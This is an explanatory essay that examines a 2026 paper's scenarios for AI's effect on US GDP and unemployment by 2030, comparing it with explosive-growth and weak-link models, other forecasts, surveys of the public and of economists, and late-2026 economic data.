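Even as ideas get harder to find, research can still matter a great deal by 2030 if AI multiplies research effort several times over. Faster research adds little in the model because AI never raises research input by more than a third. The last row is optimistic because it assumes that ten times the effort produces ideas ten times as fast, with no duplicated work.

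### Why AI helps research so little

In the model, research uses the same mix of work as the rest of the economy, so physical tasks that AI cannot do hold it back as much as they hold back everything else. This is realistic for research that depends on laboratories, field trials or patients, but it fits AI research poorly, which is mostly programming, mathematics and experiments on computers.

The fixed budget share also keeps the effect down. If AI made each dollar of research more productive, companies would have reason to spend more on it, but in the model they cannot. The model also assumes that a new idea raises productivity as soon as someone finds it, which makes the effect larger. In reality, a new drug takes years of trials before anyone benefits.

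The largest omission is that new ideas don't make AI better. In the model, an idea makes people more productive at everything they do, but it doesn't automate any of their work. AI's abilities follow paths that the authors chose in advance. Korinek and colleagues write that the gains from recursive self-improvement are in effect "hard-coded" into the gain per task. The same applies to the affected mass.

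The 0.61 percent covers only what AI adds to general knowledge, so it does not contradict the explorer. Any effect of self-improving AI is in the rest of the 32.4 percent. Nobody can separate it out, because the paper does not say how fast AI would have advanced without improving itself.

Fixing the paths in advance also leaves out a feedback loop. A richer economy could pay for more AI research and chips, which would produce better AI and make the economy richer still. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they omit important feedback of this kind and call their research effect "likely a lower bound". At least two economists who reviewed the draft argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

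### When feedback fades and when it explodes

In the scenario model, the feedback between ideas and research fades because each round adds less than the one before. Suppose a discovery raises the stock of ideas by 1 percent. GDP eventually rises by about 0.9 percent and research by the same amount, which adds another 0.3 percent to the stock of ideas. The next round adds 0.1 percent, and the total increase in the stock of ideas settles at about 1.5 percent.

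The ratio of 0.3 is much lower than those Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* for a model in which ideas also improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Their ratio is 0.95 if AI continues the pattern of past automation across American business, and 2.06 if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. When the ratio is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth accelerates without limit. Economists call this a singularity because output in the equations becomes infinite at a definite date, though a real economy would run into some limit that the equations leave out.

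Ideas are about as hard to find in Jones and Tonetti's model as in the scenarios, with an exponent of 3 instead of 2.86. So the gap between 0.3 and 0.95 comes almost entirely from the link between ideas and automation, which the scenario model lacks.

### The case for explosive growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the basic argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). As Jones and Tonetti summarize it, growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, though bottlenecks may prevent this. Once machines do all the research, the number of researchers depends on how many machines the economy can build rather than on the number of people, and the economy can build more machines as output grows.

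A later model needs much less automation to produce explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors that form a feedback loop, as when better software speeds up work on other technologies. It adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity in less than six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

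That result depends most on the premise that AI completely automates software research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster, and that workforce produces still better systems. But researchers also need computers to run experiments and data to train models, and a shortage of either could slow progress however many AI researchers there were.

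Other models reach explosive growth without relying on research alone. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia study an economy in which activity generates data and data allows machines to take over more tasks. More data or more capital alone gives only finite growth, but together they produce runaway growth. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the wider literature, conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough without automated production. This is a reason for caution about the scenarios, which leave out robots and so leave people in charge of all physical production.

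### The case for weak links

Jones and Tonetti's main objection is that speeding up part of the economy does little while other parts stay slow. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI made the tasks now done by software infinitely productive and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent at the scenarios' elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The general formula is

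$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where s is the share of GDP that becomes infinitely productive. If s is one third, roughly the share Jones and Tonetti assign to cognitive labor, GDP rises by 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. At 0.3, the value they prefer, it rises by only 18 percent. The formula leaves out the gain from moving the freed workers elsewhere, which adds a lot in the scenario model.

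Gains can still be very large once few weak links remain. If only 5 percent of the economy stayed as it was, the same formula would put output at 20 times its old level with an elasticity of 0.5, or 3.6 times with 0.3. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. For example, computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

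When Jones and Tonetti simulate the future, they find acceleration in both of their cases, but it is slow:

| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback ratio | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, near 10% by 2040 |
| Eventual result if people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero | 19% growth a year | infinite output around 2060 |

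The first case shows how slow such a loop can be. Growth is rising toward 19 percent a year, yet in 2060 income per person is only 13 percent above its old trend. In the second case, a simple version of the equations reaches infinity after 23 years, but the full simulation takes about 40 because the weak links have to disappear first. In both cases, growth eventually slows if people always have to do some essential task.

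These dates rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks American industries had automated since 1950, an approach they call "heroic". From its answers, they calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across private business. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They also call the paper's numbers preliminary.

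### Where the two sides disagree

Two of the scenario paper's authors have written on opposite sides of this debate. Anton Korinek co-wrote the six-year simulation. Charles Jones wrote the weak-links papers, but he also helped write the 2019 paper that showed how explosive growth could happen. The small research effect in the scenarios is therefore weak evidence of what either of them expects from self-improving AI.

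Despite their different headline results, both sides accept that ideas get harder to find, that automation can feed back into research, and that slow tasks limit the gains. Davidson and colleagues find that an explosion can still happen despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti also get one once the last weak links are gone.

They disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining work. Davidson and colleagues start from an economy in which AI already does all software research. Jones and Tonetti derive the pace of automation from history, and even their fast case assumes only that the whole economy will come to resemble the computer industry. That history is a poor guide if AI research becomes fully automatic within a few years. The six-year countdown, however, starts only once people no longer do any of that research.

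Adding the missing feedback would not necessarily produce the extreme scenario. Jones and Tonetti include it, and growth in their fast case is a little over 6 percent in 2030, closer to the substantial scenario's final-year rate of 5.4 percent than to the extreme scenario's 15.4 percent. Their figure is also high partly because the fast case starts from growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate.

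### How far AI could speed up its own research

Outsiders have little way of knowing how far AI companies have automated their own research. The first recommendation to policymakers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is to get that information. At Anthropic, agents now work more hours than employees do, but Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck.

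A bottleneck of this kind limits the speed-up even if the agents are very fast. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI could do half of the work instantly. The remaining 50 hours of human work would limit the team to twice as many projects, or fewer if the experiments had to wait for computers. The weak-link argument therefore applies inside AI companies as well as to the whole economy. But the limit rises quickly as the human part shrinks, and with only 10 hours left, the team could do ten times as many projects.

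### What faster AI research would change by 2030

This kind of speed-up in research would hardly affect the stock of ideas in the scenario model. It would raise the affected mass and the gain per task, because better models can do more kinds of work and make fewer mistakes. It could also raise the automation share if people trusted agents with whole jobs. It would affect the diffusion share less directly, because an insurer's claims department, for example, would still need time to reorganize.

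To estimate the effect of faster research using the paper's formulas, suppose the affected mass and the gain per task advanced twice as fast from mid-2026 as in each scenario, while adoption and everything else stayed the same.

| | Affected mass, 2030 | Gain per task, 2030 | GDP, percent above the no-AI path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| Modest, capability twice as fast | 0.27 | 0.30 | 2.2 |
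| Substantial | 0.30 | 0.45 | 8.9 |
| Substantial, capability twice as fast | 0.47 | 0.55 | 15.5 |

The GDP figures are calculated as if workers change occupation instantly, so the result for the substantial scenario is 8.9 percent rather than the published 8.3. The gain stays at 0.30 in the modest scenario.

Doubling the speed of AI progress adds only 0.6 percentage points to GDP in the modest scenario, where people use AI for a fifth of what it can do. It adds almost 7 points in the substantial scenario, where adoption is twice as high and each use saves more. A large acceleration inside AI companies could therefore have only a modest effect on GDP in 2030 if adoption stays slow.

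Timing also makes a visible effect by 2030 less likely. If AI took over all software research at the start of 2028, the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation would run until 2034. In models of this type, growth speeds up most near the end, so even an economy heading for a singularity could look fairly ordinary in 2030.

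## How the scenarios compare with other forecasts and with the data so far

Korinek and colleagues compare the modest scenario to estimates by Daron Acemoglu and by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. For the substantial scenario, they cite Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, among others. They compare the extreme scenario to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can. Most of the forecasts cited for the first two scenarios cover ten years or more, while most of the change in the scenarios happens in three and a half years. A scenario can therefore have a similar total effect to a forecast but reach it much faster.

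### Ten-year forecasts and a 2030 deadline

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the lowest of these estimates. He started with the tasks that AI could speed up and kept only those that firms would find profitable to hand over to it within ten years, which left about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks. He estimated that AI would cut the total cost of those tasks by roughly 14 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives a TFP gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports this gain as 0.07 percentage points a year.

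The modest scenario's TFP gain is also 0.7 percent, and it comes from similar inputs. AI takes part in 4 percent of task instances, and the gain per task of 0.30, multiplied by the labor share, gives a saving of 18 percent. But the modest scenario reaches that TFP gain by the start of 2030, and from mid-2026 on, AI adds about twice as much to TFP growth each year as Acemoglu expects.

In a 2024 study, OECD economists projected larger productivity gains from AI than the modest scenario does. They estimated how exposed each industry is to AI and took into account that industries using little AI could hold back the rest. Karger and colleagues report the OECD result as 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. The modest scenario adds about 0.13 points, which is between Acemoglu's estimate and the bottom of the OECD's range.

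The main comparison for the substantial scenario is a 2023 forecast by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani at Goldman Sachs. They estimated how much of each occupation's work AI could automate and concluded that labor productivity would grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years once adoption was widespread. The substantial scenario is faster, with GDP growth about 2 points a year higher than without AI between mid-2026 and 2030, and 3.4 points higher in the final year.

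McKinsey's 2023 report matches the substantial scenario only loosely. It estimated that generative AI alone would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2040, and that all automation technologies together could add more than 3 points. A forecast by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel is closer, at 0.5 to 1.3 points of extra TFP growth a year, compared with an average of about 0.8 in the substantial scenario.

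According to Karger and colleagues, the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The modest scenario has a gain of more than 1.5 percent by 2030, so the Penn Wharton projection is too low to be grouped with the substantial scenario.

| Extra growth because of AI, percentage points a year | Period | TFP | GDP or labor productivity |
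|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | ten years | 0.07 | |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | to 2035 | | about 0.15 |
| **Modest scenario** | mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| McKinsey, generative AI only | to 2040 | | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| OECD | ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 | |
| Aghion and Bunel | ten years | 0.5 to 1.3 | |
| Goldman Sachs | ten years | | about 1.5 |
| **Substantial scenario** | mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
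| **Extreme scenario** | mid-2026 to 2030 | 3.5 | 7.6 |

The scenario rows are averages based on the published 2030 results and the paper's formulas for mid-2026. On this scale, the substantial scenario is at the top of the range of conventional forecasts. The extreme scenario is far above all of them, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comparisons with AGI

The works that Korinek and colleagues compare with the extreme scenario are harder to add to the table because their results depend on when AGI arrives. Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) model an economy in which machines can do increasingly complex tasks, and wages collapse if machines become able to do all of them. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year after AGI. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2025) built a model that links spending on computing power to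 the share of work AI can automate, so its growth path changes with the settings. *AI 2027* is a narrative without an economic model of this kind.

Growth of 18 percent is close to the extreme scenario's 15.4 percent in its final year, but the causes differ. In an economy with AGI, no task requires a person, and growth can stay high as machines build more machines. In the extreme scenario, AI takes part in only 30 percent of task instances. Growth is fast because that share is rising quickly, and growth would slow as AI approached the ceiling on cognitive work.

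The dates differ too. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labor. Someone could accept those odds and still think 2030 is far too early for such growth.

### What 10,980 adults were asked

For the survey that accompanied the paper, the polling company Morning Consult asked US adults five questions about AI and job searches between August 11 and 23, 2026. It did not ask anyone to forecast GDP, wages or the unemployment rate. Korinek and colleagues converted each person's answers into inputs and ran the model on them.

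| Question | How the answer becomes an input | Median |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional? | Share of tasks expected by 2030 × 0.95 × 0.62 | m = 0.44 |
| For what share of the tasks AI can do will people regularly use it at work in 2030? | Midpoint of the chosen range | d = 0.40 |
| Will AI do each of five tasks alone or with workers? | "Alone" counts as 1, "most of it, with workers checking" as ½, "workers do most of it" as 0 | ψ = 0.47 |
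| How long does a task that suits today's AI take with it, compared with without it? | Logarithm of the speed-up, with slower work counted as no change | a = 0.44 |
| How many months will a worker displaced by AI in 2030 need to find a job in a new occupation? | 0.17 × 3 / months | μ = 0.064 |

The eight tasks range from routine business emails to a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Fifty-three percent of respondents said AI can already write the emails as well as a professional. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it never will.

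The median result is a GDP gain of 8.6 percent and an unemployment rate of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario's 8.3 and 4.6. But respondents disagree widely, and the middle half gave answers that imply GDP gains from 3 to 19 percent. Anthropic says in its explorer that about one respondent in ten holds views in line with the extreme scenario.

That result uses only 3,259 people's answers. Morning Consult asked a random subset of respondents about 2027 instead of 2030, and Korinek and colleagues used only the 2030 answers. They also had to leave out anyone without a usable answer to all five questions, often because the person had said "not sure". People with a definite opinion on every question may expect more or less from AI than those who are unsure.

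In the explorer, Anthropic gives different figures, a GDP gain of 10 percent and unemployment of around 5 percent. The GDP figure is probably higher because Anthropic calculated it from the median answers to five questions, whereas the 8.6 percent is the median of 3,259 separate model results. Putting the five median answers through the paper's formulas gives 10.8 percent if workers change occupations instantly, and delays like those in the substantial scenario would lower that to about 10 percent. Either method is defensible, but the five median answers together may not match any one respondent's views.

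### How much of the survey result comes from the conversion

The conversion matters most for capability. Respondents in cognitive occupations also estimated the share of their own working time spent on tasks that AI will do about as well as they can by 2030. Their median answer was 27 percent, while the median answer on the eight tasks translates to 71 percent of cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues used the figure from the eight tasks, which gives a GDP gain of almost 11 percent when combined with the other medians. With 27 percent and the same other medians, the formulas give a gain of about 4 percent.

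People may underestimate how much of their own job AI could do. They may also know about parts of the job that a list of eight tasks leaves out, such as dealing with a difficult client. The survey can't show which of these explanations matters more, although the choice between them more than halves the result.

The productivity question has the opposite problem. It is about today's AI, but the answer is used as the gain per task in 2030. Anyone who expects AI to improve would presumably give a larger figure for 2030. About 30 percent of respondents said AI saves no time even on a task that suits it, while 49 percent said it cuts the time at least in half.

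Some of the resemblance to the substantial scenario also comes from an assumption. Korinek and colleagues didn't ask respondents how much new work AI would create, so they used the substantial scenario's reinstatement ratio of 0.25 for every respondent. Using the modest scenario's 0.50 instead lowers the 10.8 percent to 8.9 percent, and using the extreme scenario's zero raises it to 12.7 percent. The survey is good evidence of what people think AI will be able to do and how widely they expect others to use it, but much weaker evidence that the public expects an economic boom.

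### Economists expect less growth, even from very capable AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected growth forecasts directly from economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Respondents gave forecasts overall and for three levels of AI progress by 2030, in a survey that took eight hours on average. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the study in March 2026, in collaboration with the Forecasting Research Institute.

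In the study's "rapid" case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. This AI is more capable than the AI in Anthropic's extreme scenario, which has no robots. Yet the median economist expected growth of only 3.3 percent a year.

| Median forecast of GDP growth, percent a year | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
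|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 averages about 2.3 percent a year in the modest scenario, 3.6 in the substantial one and nearly 8 in the extreme one. All four groups' overall forecasts are close to the modest scenario, and their forecasts for rapid AI are close to the substantial one. Even with rapid AI, the economists gave growth a one in ten chance of exceeding 5.5 percent, which is still below the extreme scenario.

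The two surveys of the public are hard to reconcile. When Karger and colleagues asked people about growth, the median answer was 2.4 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues asked different people about AI and used the model to calculate growth from their answers, which gave a median of 5.3 percent for the year before 2030. The periods differ, but an economy growing at 2.4 percent on average is unlikely to reach 5.3 percent by the end of the period without a sharp acceleration. Either people don't work out what their views of AI imply for growth, or they expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

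Economists explained their cautious growth forecasts by citing slow adoption, an aging population, possible infrastructure bottlenecks and the gradual effects of earlier technologies. AI that becomes this capable only by 2030 has little time to affect growth before then, but that doesn't explain their forecast for the late 2040s, when they expected growth of just 3.5 percent a year after two decades of such AI.

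Anthropic's model can easily reproduce their forecast if adoption is kept low. Combining the extreme scenario's affected mass with modest values for the other inputs raises GDP by about 4 percent. Growing at 3.3 percent a year instead of 2.5 percent makes roughly the same difference over five years. This fits one of the study's main findings, that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

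Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but their final sample included only 69 economists, two of them from the group they classed as well known. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for this made little difference. The survey closed in February, before most of this year's advances in AI. Economists then gave slow progress a 39 percent chance and rapid progress only 14 percent, and many would probably choose different odds now. Different odds alone would not bring their forecasts near the extreme scenario, because even the growth they expect under rapid progress is far below it.

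### Reactions to the paper

Anthropic reports that its reviewers criticized both ends of the scenarios' range. Some thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment. Other forecasts support this view, since no conventional forecast comes near that scenario. Other reviewers thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. Published forecasts give this criticism some support too, because most are above the modest scenario.

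Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, explained his doubts about very fast growth in an essay with Alex Imas. Nolan reports that they criticized the claim that the world could be ten times richer in 15 years, calculating that it would require growth of 16.6 percent a year. Growth in the final year of the extreme scenario is also 16.6 percent when converted from a log change to an ordinary percentage, but the scenario has growth that fast for only one year rather than 15.

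Moll lists five conditions for an AI growth explosion:

- automation spreads much faster than it has in the past;
- people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap;
- there is enough demand to absorb the extra output;
- no major AI-related cyber incident damages trust and investment;
- AI starts to improve itself through automated research.

The scenario model takes the speed of adoption and any gains from self-improving AI as given, and it leaves out weak demand and cyber incidents. Spending shifts away from work that AI makes cheap, but the economy still grows quickly in the extreme scenario because the freed workers and machines produce other things.

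Moll also suggests that AI insiders overestimate growth because they extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy. Moll thinks industry insiders made a similar mistake during Germany's 2022 gas crisis. The criticism applies to some of the paper's evidence, since its data on exposure and automation come from Claude and some of its productivity evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. It applies less to the model, which assumes that slow work elsewhere limits the gains.

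Karger and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Of the paper's three main scenarios, only the extreme one is in that range, at 11.9 percent. That result depends on how quickly pay adjusts. Total unemployment in the extreme scenario is 15.2 percent with very rigid pay and 3.1 percent with fully flexible pay.

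Anthropic's commercial incentives are mixed. As a company that sells AI, it benefits if customers and investors expect large productivity gains. It has less to gain from publicizing a scenario in which almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, though such warnings can also make its product seem powerful. The more practical concern is that outsiders can change the model's inputs but can't collect Anthropic's usage data themselves, so independent measurements of the same inputs would help more than guesses about motive.

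Some of the paper's critics still take the possibility of a large transformation seriously. Acemoglu, whose estimate is the lowest in the table, signed an open letter in July with more than 200 economists, executives and researchers. According to Nolan, they urged policymakers to prioritize research on AI's effects and to prepare for a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

Jack Clark told NPR that faster growth would bring in tax revenue that could help displaced workers. In the extreme scenario, that revenue would have to come largely from the owners of capital, who receive almost all of the extra income. Karger and colleagues cite researchers who argue that existing tax systems favor automation by taxing labor while letting firms deduct spending on machines. Under such a system, revenue could grow much more slowly than GDP.

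### Growth in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter, according to the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much GDP would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued.

The paper's formulas put annual GDP growth in mid-2026 at about 2.2 percent in the modest scenario, 2.7 percent in the substantial one and 3.8 percent in the extreme one. Growth in the second quarter matches the modest scenario and growth in the third exceeds the extreme one, but AI's effect on the economy can't have changed that much in three months.

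Quarterly growth is too erratic for this comparison. It fell from 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Revisions are also large. The government first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, then revised it by 0.9 points, which is more than the gap between the modest and substantial scenarios. In *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn reports a forecast of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter, which would put growth back near the substantial scenario.

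Part of AI's contribution to the strong third quarter came from building data centers, which the model doesn't cover. Brown attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by data centers and software. Building a data center adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the AI later makes anyone more productive. The scenarios count only what the economy can produce with AI. So the reviewers who see a larger AI effect in the data than the modest scenario allows may be seeing spending on AI rather than higher productivity.

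### Productivity and unemployment

Productivity growth is closer to what the scenarios describe, but it isn't decisive either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter. In the model, output per worker grows over that year by about 1.8 percent in the modest scenario, 2.2 percent in the substantial and 2.8 percent in the extreme.

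The official figure falls between the substantial and extreme scenarios, but the comparison is weak because the figure leaves out farms and government, and productivity in the business sector usually grows faster than in the economy as a whole. The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly below the substantial scenario's 2.2 percent, and a routine revision moved it above. Over the single quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, but it fell by 0.5 percent in manufacturing. Productivity can also rise for a quarter because firms sell more before they hire, without any new technology.

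The job market looks weaker than GDP. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 percent. The two figures come from different surveys, whose results often differ in a single month. Revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

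These errors and revisions are as large as the effects that would distinguish the scenarios. The model's formulas imply that in November 2026 AI would remove roughly 8,000 cognitive jobs in the modest scenario, 40,000 in the substantial one and 120,000 in the extreme one. The effect on total employment would be smaller, because some of those workers would find jobs elsewhere. A single month in which hiring falls 96,000 short of expectations could fit any of the three scenarios.

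Korinek and colleagues offer two explanations for the muted effects on jobs so far. AI's economic impact may stay small, or the economy may be at the very start of a path much closer to the extreme scenario. The model gives similar estimates for the present in both cases. By mid-2026, AI has raised GDP by about 0.6 percent in the modest scenario and 1.3 percent in the extreme one, a difference equal to about four months of ordinary growth.
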